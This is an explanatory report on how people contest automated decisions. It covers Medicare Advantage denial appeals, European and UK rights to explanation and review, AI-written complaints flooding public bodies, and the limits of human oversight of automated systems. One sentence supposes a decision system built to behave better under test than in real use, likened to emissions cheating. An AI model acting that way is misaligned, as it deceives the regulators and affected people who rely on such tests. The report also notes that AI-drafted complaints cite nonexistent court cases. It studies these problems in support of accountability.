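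Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent of the total, according to health policy organization KFF's analysis of data that insurers report to the government (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

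That comes to about 472,000 appeals and 381,000 reversals. About 9 percent of all denials were reversed (0.115 × 0.807). The other 91 percent stood, almost always because nobody appealed.

Nobody reviewed the 3.6 million denials that went without an appeal, so the 80.7 percent doesn't establish that four denials in five are wrong, nor does the 9 percent establish that insurers get more than nine in ten right. The next table shows how much the overall error rate depends on those unreviewed denials. For simplicity, it treats every overturned denial as an error and every upheld denial as correct.

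| Assumed share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials left standing | Share of all wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 363,000 | 51% |
| 40% | 1.45 million | 21% |
| 80.7% (same as appealed denials) | 2.93 million | 11.5% |

The same published figures are therefore compatible with an appeals process that catches every error and with one that misses almost nine in ten.

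If people mainly appeal when they have a strong case, the lower assumptions are more realistic. Some figures from traditional (government-run) Medicare fit this idea. In 2022, only 1.5 percent of denials for certain medical equipment led to an appeal, and 63.9 percent of those appeals succeeded. For non-emergency ambulance transport, 19.6 percent of denials led to an appeal, and 26.3 percent of those appeals succeeded. But the two services differ in many other ways, so careful choice of cases may not explain the difference in success rates.

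The trend in Medicare Advantage suggests that unappealed denials contain many errors. The appeal rate rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024, yet insurers overturned more than 80 percent of appealed denials in every year. If people who appealed in 2019 had already picked out nearly all the winnable cases, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have dropped sharply. Many of the denials that people did not appeal in 2019 would therefore probably have been reversed too, although the mix of patients and requests changed over those years. The trend does not show what share would have been reversed, but independent doctors could estimate it by reviewing a random sample of unappealed denials.

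The rise in appeals is also evidence against a general decline in people's willingness to contest decisions. All of the increase in the appeal rate had occurred by 2023, when the rate was 11.7 percent, and it was not much lower in 2024. Reversals grew from a little over 6 percent of all denials in 2019 to about 9 percent in 2024.

An overturned denial may not have been a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. If a doctor's office forgets to attach a scan and sends it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both to refuse at first and to approve later. The patient still waits longer for care. Insurers also decide these appeals themselves, and an insurer might approve a small claim because defending the denial would cost more than paying.

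The figures are even less informative about automation. Insurers report how many requests they decided, how many they approved and what happened on appeal, but they do not report which decisions AI helped to make. A rise or fall in appeals could come from new software, new rules or a change in how doctors fill in forms. Medicare's administrators are collecting more detailed data in 2026, by plan and type of service, which should show where denials are concentrated but not which ones involved AI.

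In January 2026 the US government began testing AI in prior authorization for selected services under traditional Medicare in six states. The results will be hard to interpret because the test introduces the authorization requirement and the technology together. If patients in those states have more trouble getting care than patients elsewhere, the requirement alone could explain it.

### Why people do not appeal

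Some people have good reasons not to appeal. A patient may recover, choose another treatment or learn that the insurer was right. A low appeal rate is a sign of trouble only if some people with good cases don't appeal, and the reasons people give for not appealing suggest that this happens.

The communication scholar Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about platforms' removal of their posts. *Designing for Contestation* reports that 230 appealed and 245 chose not to. Some of those who did not appeal did not know how, and others expected no answer. The appellants' experience suggests that this pessimism was often reasonable. Some had found a notice that they could appeal but no instructions, some never heard back, and some could not reach a human being. The near-even split is weak evidence about platform users in general, since people who answer a survey about deleted posts probably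 care about them more than most.

*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) examined housing decisions through interviews with applicants, officials and the people who help applicants. The applicants were members of the Irula, an indigenous community near Chennai in India, and people looking for affordable housing around Boston. Neither place used algorithms to make the decisions, so the obstacles to challenging them existed without automation.

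Near Chennai, applying for government housing took years. An applicant needed a free land deed before she could build on the site. Coordinators and a lawyer from a local charity helped people assemble their documents and deal with the district administration. The study found that clear information was necessary but not enough for people to contest decisions. They also needed someone to help them throughout the process, which could mean starting long before there was a decision to appeal. The study calls this *accompaniment*, a term borrowed from the physician Paul Farmer, who used it for continuing support to patients beyond medical care.

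The researchers reached the Irula applicants through the charity, so the people they met there had at least some support. Applicants with no helper may give up sooner and would be harder for a researcher to find. The finding also suggests how automation could weaken a right of appeal that remains in law. If an agency moves its applications online and closes its local offices, people may be able to get the appeal form more easily but lose the clerk who used to help them complete it. The study did not follow any agency through such a change, so this remains a hypothesis.

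Other people may not feel wronged at all. The study cites earlier research on vulnerable people facing high-stakes AI decisions, such as those about loans and jobs. They were more inclined to accept the system's authority, or feel indebted to it, than to doubt it or feel unjustly treated. A person who thinks the computer must be right does not get past the first of the four steps, noticing an apparent error.

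The presence of a human decision-maker may have a similar effect. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who let out holiday homes, then ran an experiment in which 223 participants read about a city that used software to find illegal holiday rentals, either with a human involved or fully automatically. Participants saw the arrangement with a human as more competent and better intentioned. Those who thought the decision-maker competent and honest also tended to think the process fair.

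The experiment measured opinions, not whether the human would correct more mistakes or whether participants would have appealed. But if adding an official makes a process seem fairer without making it more accurate, some people may accept wrong decisions they would otherwise have contested.

### Rights to an explanation and a human review

The strongest general rights against automated decisions are in Europe. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization may make a significant, solely automated decision about a person only if a contract with the person requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorizes it. In the contract and consent cases, the organization must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Yurrita and colleagues also describe these safeguards.

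These safeguards do not automatically apply when a law authorizes the automation, as it might for a housing benefit. That law must contain suitable protections of its own, so the woman's rights would depend partly on what her legislature wrote. An agency may also be able to avoid Article 22 by having an official make the final decision, provided the official does more than approve the software's output.

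The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Without that ruling, the applicant could have faced a bank that did not know how the score worked and a scoring company that denied making the decision. Many institutions that rely on a supplier's software put people in the same position. Stewart points out that the judgment left open whether people may test the scoring system themselves.

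In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered what an organization must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to access their data, entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims that part of the information is a trade secret, it must disclose that part to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

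The court suggested that an organization might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the testing Stewart wants, but the organization would choose which changes to describe. An applicant told that a higher income would have got her the contract still does not know whether a different address would have done so. The ruling also concerns information, so someone who receives a good explanation and finds an error in it must still find another way to get the decision changed.

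Article 86 of the European Union's *AI Act* adds a right to an explanation that can apply even when a human makes the final decision. It covers decisions that an organization bases on output from a high-risk AI system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education and access to essential services. A person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not entitle her to a second decision, an independent reviewer or the evidence behind the explanation.

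It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act's timetable (Article 113) through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Most of the Act, including Article 86, has applied since August 2, 2026, but the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems in the listed uses until December 2, 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk. An organization that receives a request before then could argue that no system yet meets the legal definition.

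According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Act's high-risk requirements will cover a system already on the market before December 2, 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate rule. A company that cannot easily replace its old software could remain outside the requirements for years, and the exemption gives it a reason not to make large changes. The courts may have to decide whether people subject to such a system would also lose the right to an explanation.

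The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules let organizations automate significant decisions entirely in many more situations, but keep tighter limits on using sensitive data such as health records. The organization must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and ministers can make further rules about what counts as meaningful involvement.

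The British change relaxes the limits on what organizations may automate but keeps the safeguards for people who object, so more depends on people noticing errors and pursuing them. The Act gives them no general right to test the system or to have someone outside the organization review the decision.

### A proposal to let people test the system

Stewart proposes a right he calls *counterfactual interrogation*. After an adverse decision, the affected person would have 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the system. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her case and see how the result changed. She would not see the system's code or training data.

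In his invented example, a hiring system rejects Maria, a 58-year-old engineer, because she scored 0.42 and needed 0.60. When she changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Maria now has specific evidence for an appeal, and the employer has to justify the difference. The difference does not prove illegal discrimination, since the employer may have a legitimate explanation.

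The idea's main benefit is that the person who suspects the error chooses the tests. Stewart acknowledges several of its practical weaknesses. A company could program its system to behave better during tests than in real decisions, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. He suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test cases differently. Many applicants would also need help deciding what to test, so he proposes standard sets of tests and publicly funded services to run them. He presents no trial of the scheme, and his court cases cannot show how many more wrong decisions it would correct.

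The scheme would also require organizations to keep the version of the system that made each decision, because a test on newer software might produce a different answer. A company that builds its own system could do this fairly easily. A benefit agency that rents its software would need the supplier to preserve old versions and build the test service. Stewart proposes using contracts to pass these duties on to suppliers. An agency with no realistic alternative to its supplier would find this hardest.

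## What happens when AI makes complaints and appeals cheap to write?

Most people who receive a wrong decision never contest it, partly because doing so takes so much effort. AI chatbots can now do some of that work. The woman whose housing benefit the agency refused could upload her letter and payslips, ask a chatbot whether back wages count as regular income, and have a four-page appeal within minutes, but someone at the tribunal would still have to read it.

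Researchers use the term *administrative burden* for the effort of dealing with government. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) follows earlier work in dividing this burden into three kinds, and explains how AI can reduce each. *Learning costs* come from finding out what the rules are and who qualifies, which a chatbot can make easier by putting a regulation into plain language. *Compliance costs* come from completing the steps, such as writing a legal argument and attaching the right documents, tasks AI can help with. *Psychological costs* include the strain of explaining the same problem to one official after another, which an AI system can reduce by keeping track of the case and drafting each reply.

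In a simple model, people appeal if the value of winning times their estimated chance of winning exceeds the cost of appealing. Suppose a refusal costs a claimant $400, and she would pay $250 to avoid the paperwork. She appeals only if she thinks her chance of winning is above 62.5 percent (250/400). If a chatbot cuts the cost of appealing to $20, she appeals at any chance above 5 percent. The new appellants will include people with a 50 percent chance and people with a 10 percent chance, so the model predicts more corrections but a lower success rate. The success rate might fall only slightly, because people often misjudge their chances. In Medicare Advantage, insurers kept reversing more than 80 percent of appealed denials as the appeal rate rose.

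Businesses can also use AI to write claims. Claims management companies, which pursue compensation for people in return for a share of it, were sending out template claims for delayed flights long before chatbots existed. A few people also file large numbers of hopeless claims, and until now the effort of writing them has kept such people rare.

When a submission becomes easier to write, it is no less work for the recipient, who usually cannot ignore it. In the United Kingdom, people can request information from public bodies under freedom of information (FOI) law, and Leiu explains in *Dealing with AI-assisted FOIA requests* that using AI does not in itself make a request invalid.

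### More submissions and longer ones

*Flooding* is an AI-enabled surge in the number or complexity of submissions that strains the body receiving them. Schmitz and colleagues call a rise in number *quantitative* flooding and a rise in length or complexity *qualitative* flooding. A chatbot can add to the first by telling people about a right of appeal they had never heard of, and to the second by turning a one-paragraph complaint into 20 pages.

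When complaints become both more numerous and longer, the two effects on workload multiply. In a hypothetical example, a complaints office receives 1,000 complaints a month and spends 30 minutes on each, which takes all of its 500 staff hours. Complaints then rise by 20 percent, and each takes 45 minutes because it is longer. The office now needs 900 hours. With 500, it can handle only 667 of the 1,200 complaints, so the backlog grows by 533 a month. An annual report that counted only complaints received would show a 20 percent increase, which would look manageable.

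Longer submissions can also hurt the people who send them. *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, guidance from the British information rights regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes accounts from staff who handle FOI requests. They describe AI-assisted requests as broader and sometimes so unclear that staff find it hard to tell what information the person wants. mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) points out that an authority that has to ask for clarification gets a fresh 20 working days to respond. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Using AI to make FOI requests* warns that authorities are also more likely to refuse a complex request on cost grounds.

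### Eighty-four possible surges

Schmitz and colleagues made the broadest attempt so far to find where flooding may be happening. For each of 12 countries, they asked a language model with web access to name services that might be affected in 13 areas of government, such as benefits, courts and taxes. This produced 2,288 candidates. Further automated searches gathered evidence on most of them, and a human reviewer decided which to include.

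To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make submissions easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Eighty-four cases in 11 jurisdictions qualified. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. In 87 percent of cases, people seemed to be using AI to write text and handling the rest of the process themselves. Submissions had become longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, including 42 where both happened.

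Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. They also received letters more than 4,000 pages long. In Brazil, people used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefit.

The 84 cases are 3.7 percent of the candidates, but this is not an estimate of how common flooding is, because the candidates were not a random sample. The model selected services that AI might be affecting. Most of the services that dropped out did so because nobody had publicly blamed AI, which could mean that nothing had happened or that nobody had mentioned it. Schmitz and colleagues think they probably missed many real cases and may have included some false ones.

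The dataset cannot establish that AI caused the increases either. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require officials in many countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. But the mistake could be a shared one, because officials read the same news and it is more comfortable to blame a backlog on a new technology than on a shortage of staff. Their judgment deserves more trust when it concerns the text itself, since a clerk who has read complaints for ten years can tell that the writing has changed. The reasons people are complaining are much harder to infer from a rising total.

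### What staff report and what officials have counted

In November 2026 the Guardian reported on AI-assisted submissions to British councils and the offices of members of Parliament. According to an AI-assisted summary by Media Drum World, a caseworker told the newspaper that half of her office's emails now involved some form of AI. Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, said complaints used to be about two pages long and most were now around ten times that length.

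Reana Steyn, head of South Africa's National Financial Ombud, gave a similar account in March 2026. The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk* reports that complaints that used to take a paragraph or two now sometimes reach 150 or 200 pages. Some cite court cases that do not exist, which her staff still have to look up. Companies are also using AI to write their replies to complaints.

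These people are well placed to notice a change, but they were giving impressions, and they may remember the worst examples best. None of them had compared samples of complaints from before and after chatbots became common.

The president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes, said AI was the only reasonable explanation for most of the rise in its cases. *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (Tomlinson and Meers, 2026) reports that the Commission used to receive a little over 30,000 cases a year. It received about 40,000 in 2023–24 and about 44,000 in 2024–25, and expected 50,000 to 55,000 the following year. Tomlinson and Meers say it remains unclear how much of the rise is due to AI, because changes in the law and local conditions also affect how many people bring cases. The Commission is adding a question about AI use to its forms, which could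 provide better evidence if people answer honestly.

Official statistics elsewhere show large increases in some places and decreases in others. The tribunal figures below come from the British government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The figures on information requests come from its *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) and from New Zealand's Public Service Commission (2026).

| Cases or requests | Number received or completed | Change | Source |
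|---|---|---|---|
| British benefit appeals, April–June 2026 | 46,000 | Up 55% in a year | *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* |
| British single employment claims, April–June 2026 | 14,000 | Up 28% in a year | *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* |
| British immigration and asylum appeals, April–June 2026 | 22,000 | Down 21% in a year | *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* |
| Requests to British central government, January–March 2026 | 20,592 | Down 10% in a year | *Freedom of Information statistics* |
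| Requests completed by New Zealand agencies, January–June 2026 | 44,431 | Up 3% on the previous six months | Public Service Commission |

None of these figures are broken down by whether AI was used to write the submission. British appeals over Disability Living Allowance rose by 187 percent, while those over Universal Credit rose by 48 percent. Chatbots are available to both groups of claimants, so something specific to the benefits probably explains part of the difference.

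The trend in information requests also depends on the period chosen. Requests to British central government reached a record 23,547 in April–June 2025, according to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2025), but the first quarter of 2026 had the fewest requests of any first quarter since 2023. These totals may be a poor guide to either trend because, as Rosenbaum notes in *Asking for more*, requests to the National Archives for old military service records have distorted them.

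Backlogs have other causes too. British employment tribunals had 70,000 single claims open at the end of June 2026, 51 percent more than a year earlier. They received 14,000 new claims that quarter and closed 6,100. But the percentages in the statistics imply that they received about 11,000 and closed about 6,500 in the same quarter of 2025, so the backlog would have grown even without the latest rise in claims.

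The ICO's record shows that it can handle little extra demand. It answered 88 percent of data protection complaints within 90 days in late 2023, but only 12 percent a year later, according to ITPro's *ICO admits it's too slow dealing with complaints*. Complaints had risen by only about 8 percent, and the ICO was short of staff. New Zealand's agencies, by contrast, completed a record number of requests in one half-year and answered 98.4 percent on time.

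### Good claims that people never used to make

Some of the new submissions may be appeals that the system should have been receiving all along. Patients left about 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials unappealed in 2024. If chatbots doubled the appeal rate, insurers would receive roughly 472,000 more appeals. Even if only half succeeded, far below the current success rate, about 236,000 more denials would be reversed.

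Governments sometimes budget on the assumption that some eligible people won't claim benefits. Schmitz and colleagues note that the British Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. If AI helps the rest to claim, spending will exceed the budget even if every new claim is valid. The finance ministry may see this as a flood of claims, although these people were legally entitled to the money.

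AI may be especially useful to people who have the most trouble writing formal letters. Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* describes an American study that found signs of AI-written text in 18 percent of complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The American experience suggests that the tools may especially help people with weaker English. A chatbot could explain to an Irula family how to apply for a house, but unlike a human helper, it could not go to the district office and ask why their land deed had not arrived.

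It is too early to tell from British benefit appeals whether the new cases are weaker. Claimants won 60 percent of the appeals decided at a hearing in April–June 2026, the same share as a year earlier, although new appeals had risen by 55 percent. But the average case took 37 weeks to finish, so many of those decided in that quarter began before appeals started to rise in late 2025. If AI has brought in weaker cases, most of them would not have reached a hearing yet.

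If a smaller share of appeals succeeded, the tribunal might still be correcting at least as many errors as before, because a rise in appeals can make up for weaker review. But a tired tribunal that skims long appeals could miss so many good cases that it corrects fewer errors despite the extra appeals.

### Who loses out from each response

Governments had explicitly responded to AI-driven demand in 56 percent of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, usually with small measures such as advice on using AI. Governments' options differ in how soon they work and who they keep out.

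| Response | Speed | Who may lose out | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast where people can already pay online | People with little money, including those with strong cases | Long submissions from people who pay |
| Length limits | Fast | People with complicated cases or trouble summarizing them | A rise in numbers |
| Identity checks | Fast if a digital identity system exists, otherwise slow | People without the right documents or internet access | Long submissions |
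| More staff | Slower, because of hiring and training | Nobody directly | Costs that rise with demand |
| AI triage | Fairly fast for a tool that does one task | People whose complaints the software misreads | Reliance on the tool |
| Simpler procedures | Often years | Few people, if the forms allow for unusual cases | The existing backlog |

Fees and similar obstacles are attractive in a crisis because an agency can introduce them faster than it can train new caseworkers. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Schmitz and colleagues expect such obstacles to protect agencies from collapse but to disadvantage poorer and less confident people. Fees can deter people who can't afford them, even when their cases are strong.

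Britain's immigration tribunal already charges for appeals, for reasons unrelated to AI. Of the cases it closed in April to June 2026, 17 percent, or about 2,900 appeals, ended because the fee wasn't paid, up from 9 percent a year earlier. Appellants won 38 percent of the appeals that judges decided. Some of the 2,900 people might therefore have won, although others may have given up because they had no case.

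TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that some organizations are considering word limits or structured forms in place of an open text box. Length limits are less harmful if the office still accepts supporting documents separately. Identity checks can keep people out, but they also let an agency fill in details it already has and limit how often one person submits the same thing.

Other restrictions are narrower. According to the law firm Wiggin, the ICO's guidance says authorities may consider refusing requests that are excessively burdensome or that use AI to ask repeatedly for much the same information. After a surge of objections to official home valuations, many of them from companies that took a fee, the Netherlands stopped the companies from collecting fees on certain types of requests. Owners could still object for themselves.

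Simpler procedures are slower to introduce, but they can reduce the work for both sides. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) describes how the charity's website WhatDoTheyKnow publishes information requests, so other people may not need to ask the same question. It suggests that complaints should likewise lead to improvements for everyone. If 300 claimants appeal because the benefit software counts back wages as regular income, the agency could correct the rule and reopen the affected files instead of waiting for 300 hearings. An ombudsman with the power to investigate without a complaint, such as the Welsh one, could examine the rule before most of those claimants appealed.

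### When the complaints office needs AI to read complaints

In 21 of Schmitz and colleagues' cases, agencies had introduced AI tools in response to the surge. Most of these tools handled a single step, such as detecting fake medical certificates. Many British councils are also testing AI for *triage*, the sorting of cases by type and urgency. The University of Warwick's *AI in LA triage services* links this to shortages of staff and money.

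A triage tool might summarize each complaint, assign it to a category, and put the most urgent ones first. The woman's appeal could be 20 pages of chatbot prose, with the sentence about back wages on page 14. If the summary leaves out that sentence, the caseworker sees an ordinary dispute about income and may reject it. The tribunal would record a failed appeal, and its statistics would not show that the caseworker never saw her main point.

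The same software could also make it easier to correct mistakes. It could detect that hundreds of complaints concern back wages, even if each claimant described the problem differently, and send them together to someone who can change the rule. A tool that only reorders the queue is less dangerous than one that selects which complaints a person will read, as long as staff eventually reach the end of the queue.

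Dependence can develop even if the tool works well. The invented office with 1,200 complaints a month and 500 staff hours could buy software that cuts the time per complaint from 45 minutes to 20. It would then need only 400 hours, and its managers might reduce the staff to match. If the supplier withdrew the product or an update made the summaries unreliable, the remaining staff could deal with 533 complaints a month by hand, down from 667 before the office bought the software.

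The office would also find it harder to drop the tool because of its errors. A complaint that the software had misread a case would go to the same software, and the office might not have enough staff to check the complaint without its help. Schmitz and colleagues list reliance on the provider among the drawbacks of using AI in this way. A benefit agency that depends on one supplier for its decisions could come to depend on the same supplier, or another one, for its appeals.

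An office can limit this risk by making complaints easier for people to read. Jim Moore, an employee relations specialist quoted in Media Drum World's summary, said that many AI-written workplace complaints never state what the person wants. The office could use a form to ask everyone for half a page describing the mistake and the correction they want, with evidence attached separately. At five minutes each, staff could read 1,200 of these statements in 100 hours without any software, then decide which cases needed a closer look.

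## Do human reviewers catch the errors of the systems they supervise?

A caseworker who checks benefit software's output before a refusal letter is sent can correct a mistake without the claimant having to appeal. Many laws and policies rely on such reviewers to keep automated systems in check. Experiments cast doubt on whether this works reliably, and one medical study suggests that people may also get worse at the work the software takes over. Judges, however, seem quite willing to overrule the software they use.

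Software might wrongly count a claimant's back wages as regular income, and a caseworker might approve the resulting refusal for several reasons. She may have trusted the software's figure even with the payslips in front of her, had only a minute for the case, lacked permission to change the result, or forgotten how to calculate a claim by hand. The agency's records would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. If she no longer knows how to do the calculation, more time will help her little, and training is little use if she cannot change the result.

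### Trusting the output

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. The caseworker shows this bias if she reads "arrears" on a payslip and still accepts the software's figure, or if she never opens the file because the software did not mark the claim as unusual.

*Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the public sector, reports that decades of research show automation bias affects experts as much as novices and seems to get worse as systems improve. If one result in ten is wrong, a reviewer finds mistakes often enough to keep looking, but if only one in a thousand is wrong, she may go weeks without finding any, and trusting the software will nearly always have been right.

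Zerilli and colleagues found some research on automation in government, but little of it dealt with this bias. Some of it suggested that officials are more selective and follow an algorithm when it confirms what they already suspected. If so, claimants whom a caseworker distrusts would get less protection from her review than other people do.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how well people check an AI model's answers. In the first, 192 people recruited online answered questions that were hard without specialist knowledge. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could discuss it with GPT-4, a model from 2023. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Its accuracy was 75 percent, so a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 75 percent without catching any errors.

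Half the participants first read arguments that GPT-4 had written for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. Those questions made up only a quarter of the total, so a benefit there can easily be too small to notice in the average.

In the second experiment, participants checked longer answers by searching online, and some also received GPT-4's advice on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The advice made no overall difference. People who start with an answer may search for pages that support it, which is a form of confirmation bias. An agency that tells its staff to verify the software's results could therefore make them more confident without helping them catch more errors.

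A caseworker has an advantage over these participants because she knows the benefit rules. In an earlier, more encouraging study, people working with a chatbot did better than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues think this was probably partly because the people had knowledge the model lacked. They reanalyzed the study's data and found that people who had more than one exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But people could also have beaten the chatbot without judging its reasoning, by answering the questions they knew and accepting its answers to the rest. This strategy will work less well as models gain more of the knowledge people have.

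Recchia and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination usually beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse. Human review is therefore most promising where the reviewer knows something that the system does not. For example, the caseworker could phone the employer and ask about the unusual payment.

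### Too little time or authority

In an invented example, a caseworker has to approve the software's results on 400 claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. Checking a claim properly against the payslips takes six minutes, so if she did nothing else she could check 80 claims a day, or 20 percent of the total. If the software makes 20 mistakes a day and she cannot tell which claims are suspicious, she will find about four of them, however skeptical and skilled she is.

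Human reviewers sometimes decide too quickly to catch the software's errors. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, after software flagged a mismatch between the diagnosis and the treatment. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' sign-off cannot have been an independent check on the software.

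Reviewers need authority as well as time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer can intervene only if she understands when she needs to act and has enough control to do so. A caseworker may recognize the back-wages error but need a manager's approval to override the software. If the manager expects an explanation when she overrides the software but not when she accepts its decision, she has a reason to let doubtful refusals stand. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

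In the United Kingdom, an official who follows software without thinking about the case may also be breaking the law. Zerilli and colleagues explain that an official given a decision by statute must exercise her own discretion and generally cannot hand the decision to an outside company. They think uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches these principles. This could help the benefit claimant in court, but she would have to show how the caseworker reached the decision when she has only a letter.

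In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight. He also argued that requiring it can make matters worse by legitimizing a flawed system. An agency that might have had to abandon an unreliable program can instead promise that a person will check each result. If the program later harms someone, the agency can blame the caseworker, even though managers chose the software and set her quota.

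Green proposed requiring the agency to justify the arrangement beforehand. It would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review both. Such evidence may not exist for a new tool until people have used it, but a trial in which staff review results that do not yet affect anyone could supply some.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the overseers must be able to disregard the output or stop the system. It also calls for a design that helps them remain aware of automation bias. Zerilli and colleagues report that this bias persists in trained experts, so awareness may not help much.

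### Rare, hard cases with little practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, such as chemical works, in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. She observed that designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but still leave them the difficult tasks of monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Monitoring is hard because events that need attention are rare. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. An operator also cannot easily tell whether a computer is right if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than she does.

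Taking over is hard because operators have had little practice. Manual skills fade without use, and knowledge is easier to recall when it is used often. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than someone who runs the plant every day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

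She also noticed that the first generation of operators hides the problem, because they learned the work by doing it by hand and bring those skills to monitoring. Their successors have never run the plant without automation. At the benefit agency, review might work well for years after the software arrives, then deteriorate as the experienced caseworkers retire, even if the software stays the same. A successful trial in the first year would therefore be weak evidence that review will still work in the tenth.

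The problem is less severe in reviewing benefit claims than in running a chemical plant, because a caseworker who has forgotten a rule can look it up and does not have to act within seconds. But she still has to recognize that a claim is unusual before she thinks to look anything up.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopies at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, doctors pass a camera through the bowel, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a larger trial, they switched it on or off according to the date.

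*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The same 19 doctors, each of whom had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed all 1,443 examinations. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. The 95 percent confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

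However, the mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, midway through the study. The clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study period rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, which made almost no difference. But they did not know why doctors had referred 37 percent of the patients, so they could not fully compare the two groups.

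With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. This was a lower rate than they had achieved without help before the AI arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have become less careful, with the AI making up for only part of the decline. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate both with and without AI.

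There are also other reasons for caution. Detection fell most at the clinics that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall toward the average anyway. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination did not change. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not tell whether examinations had become more hurried.

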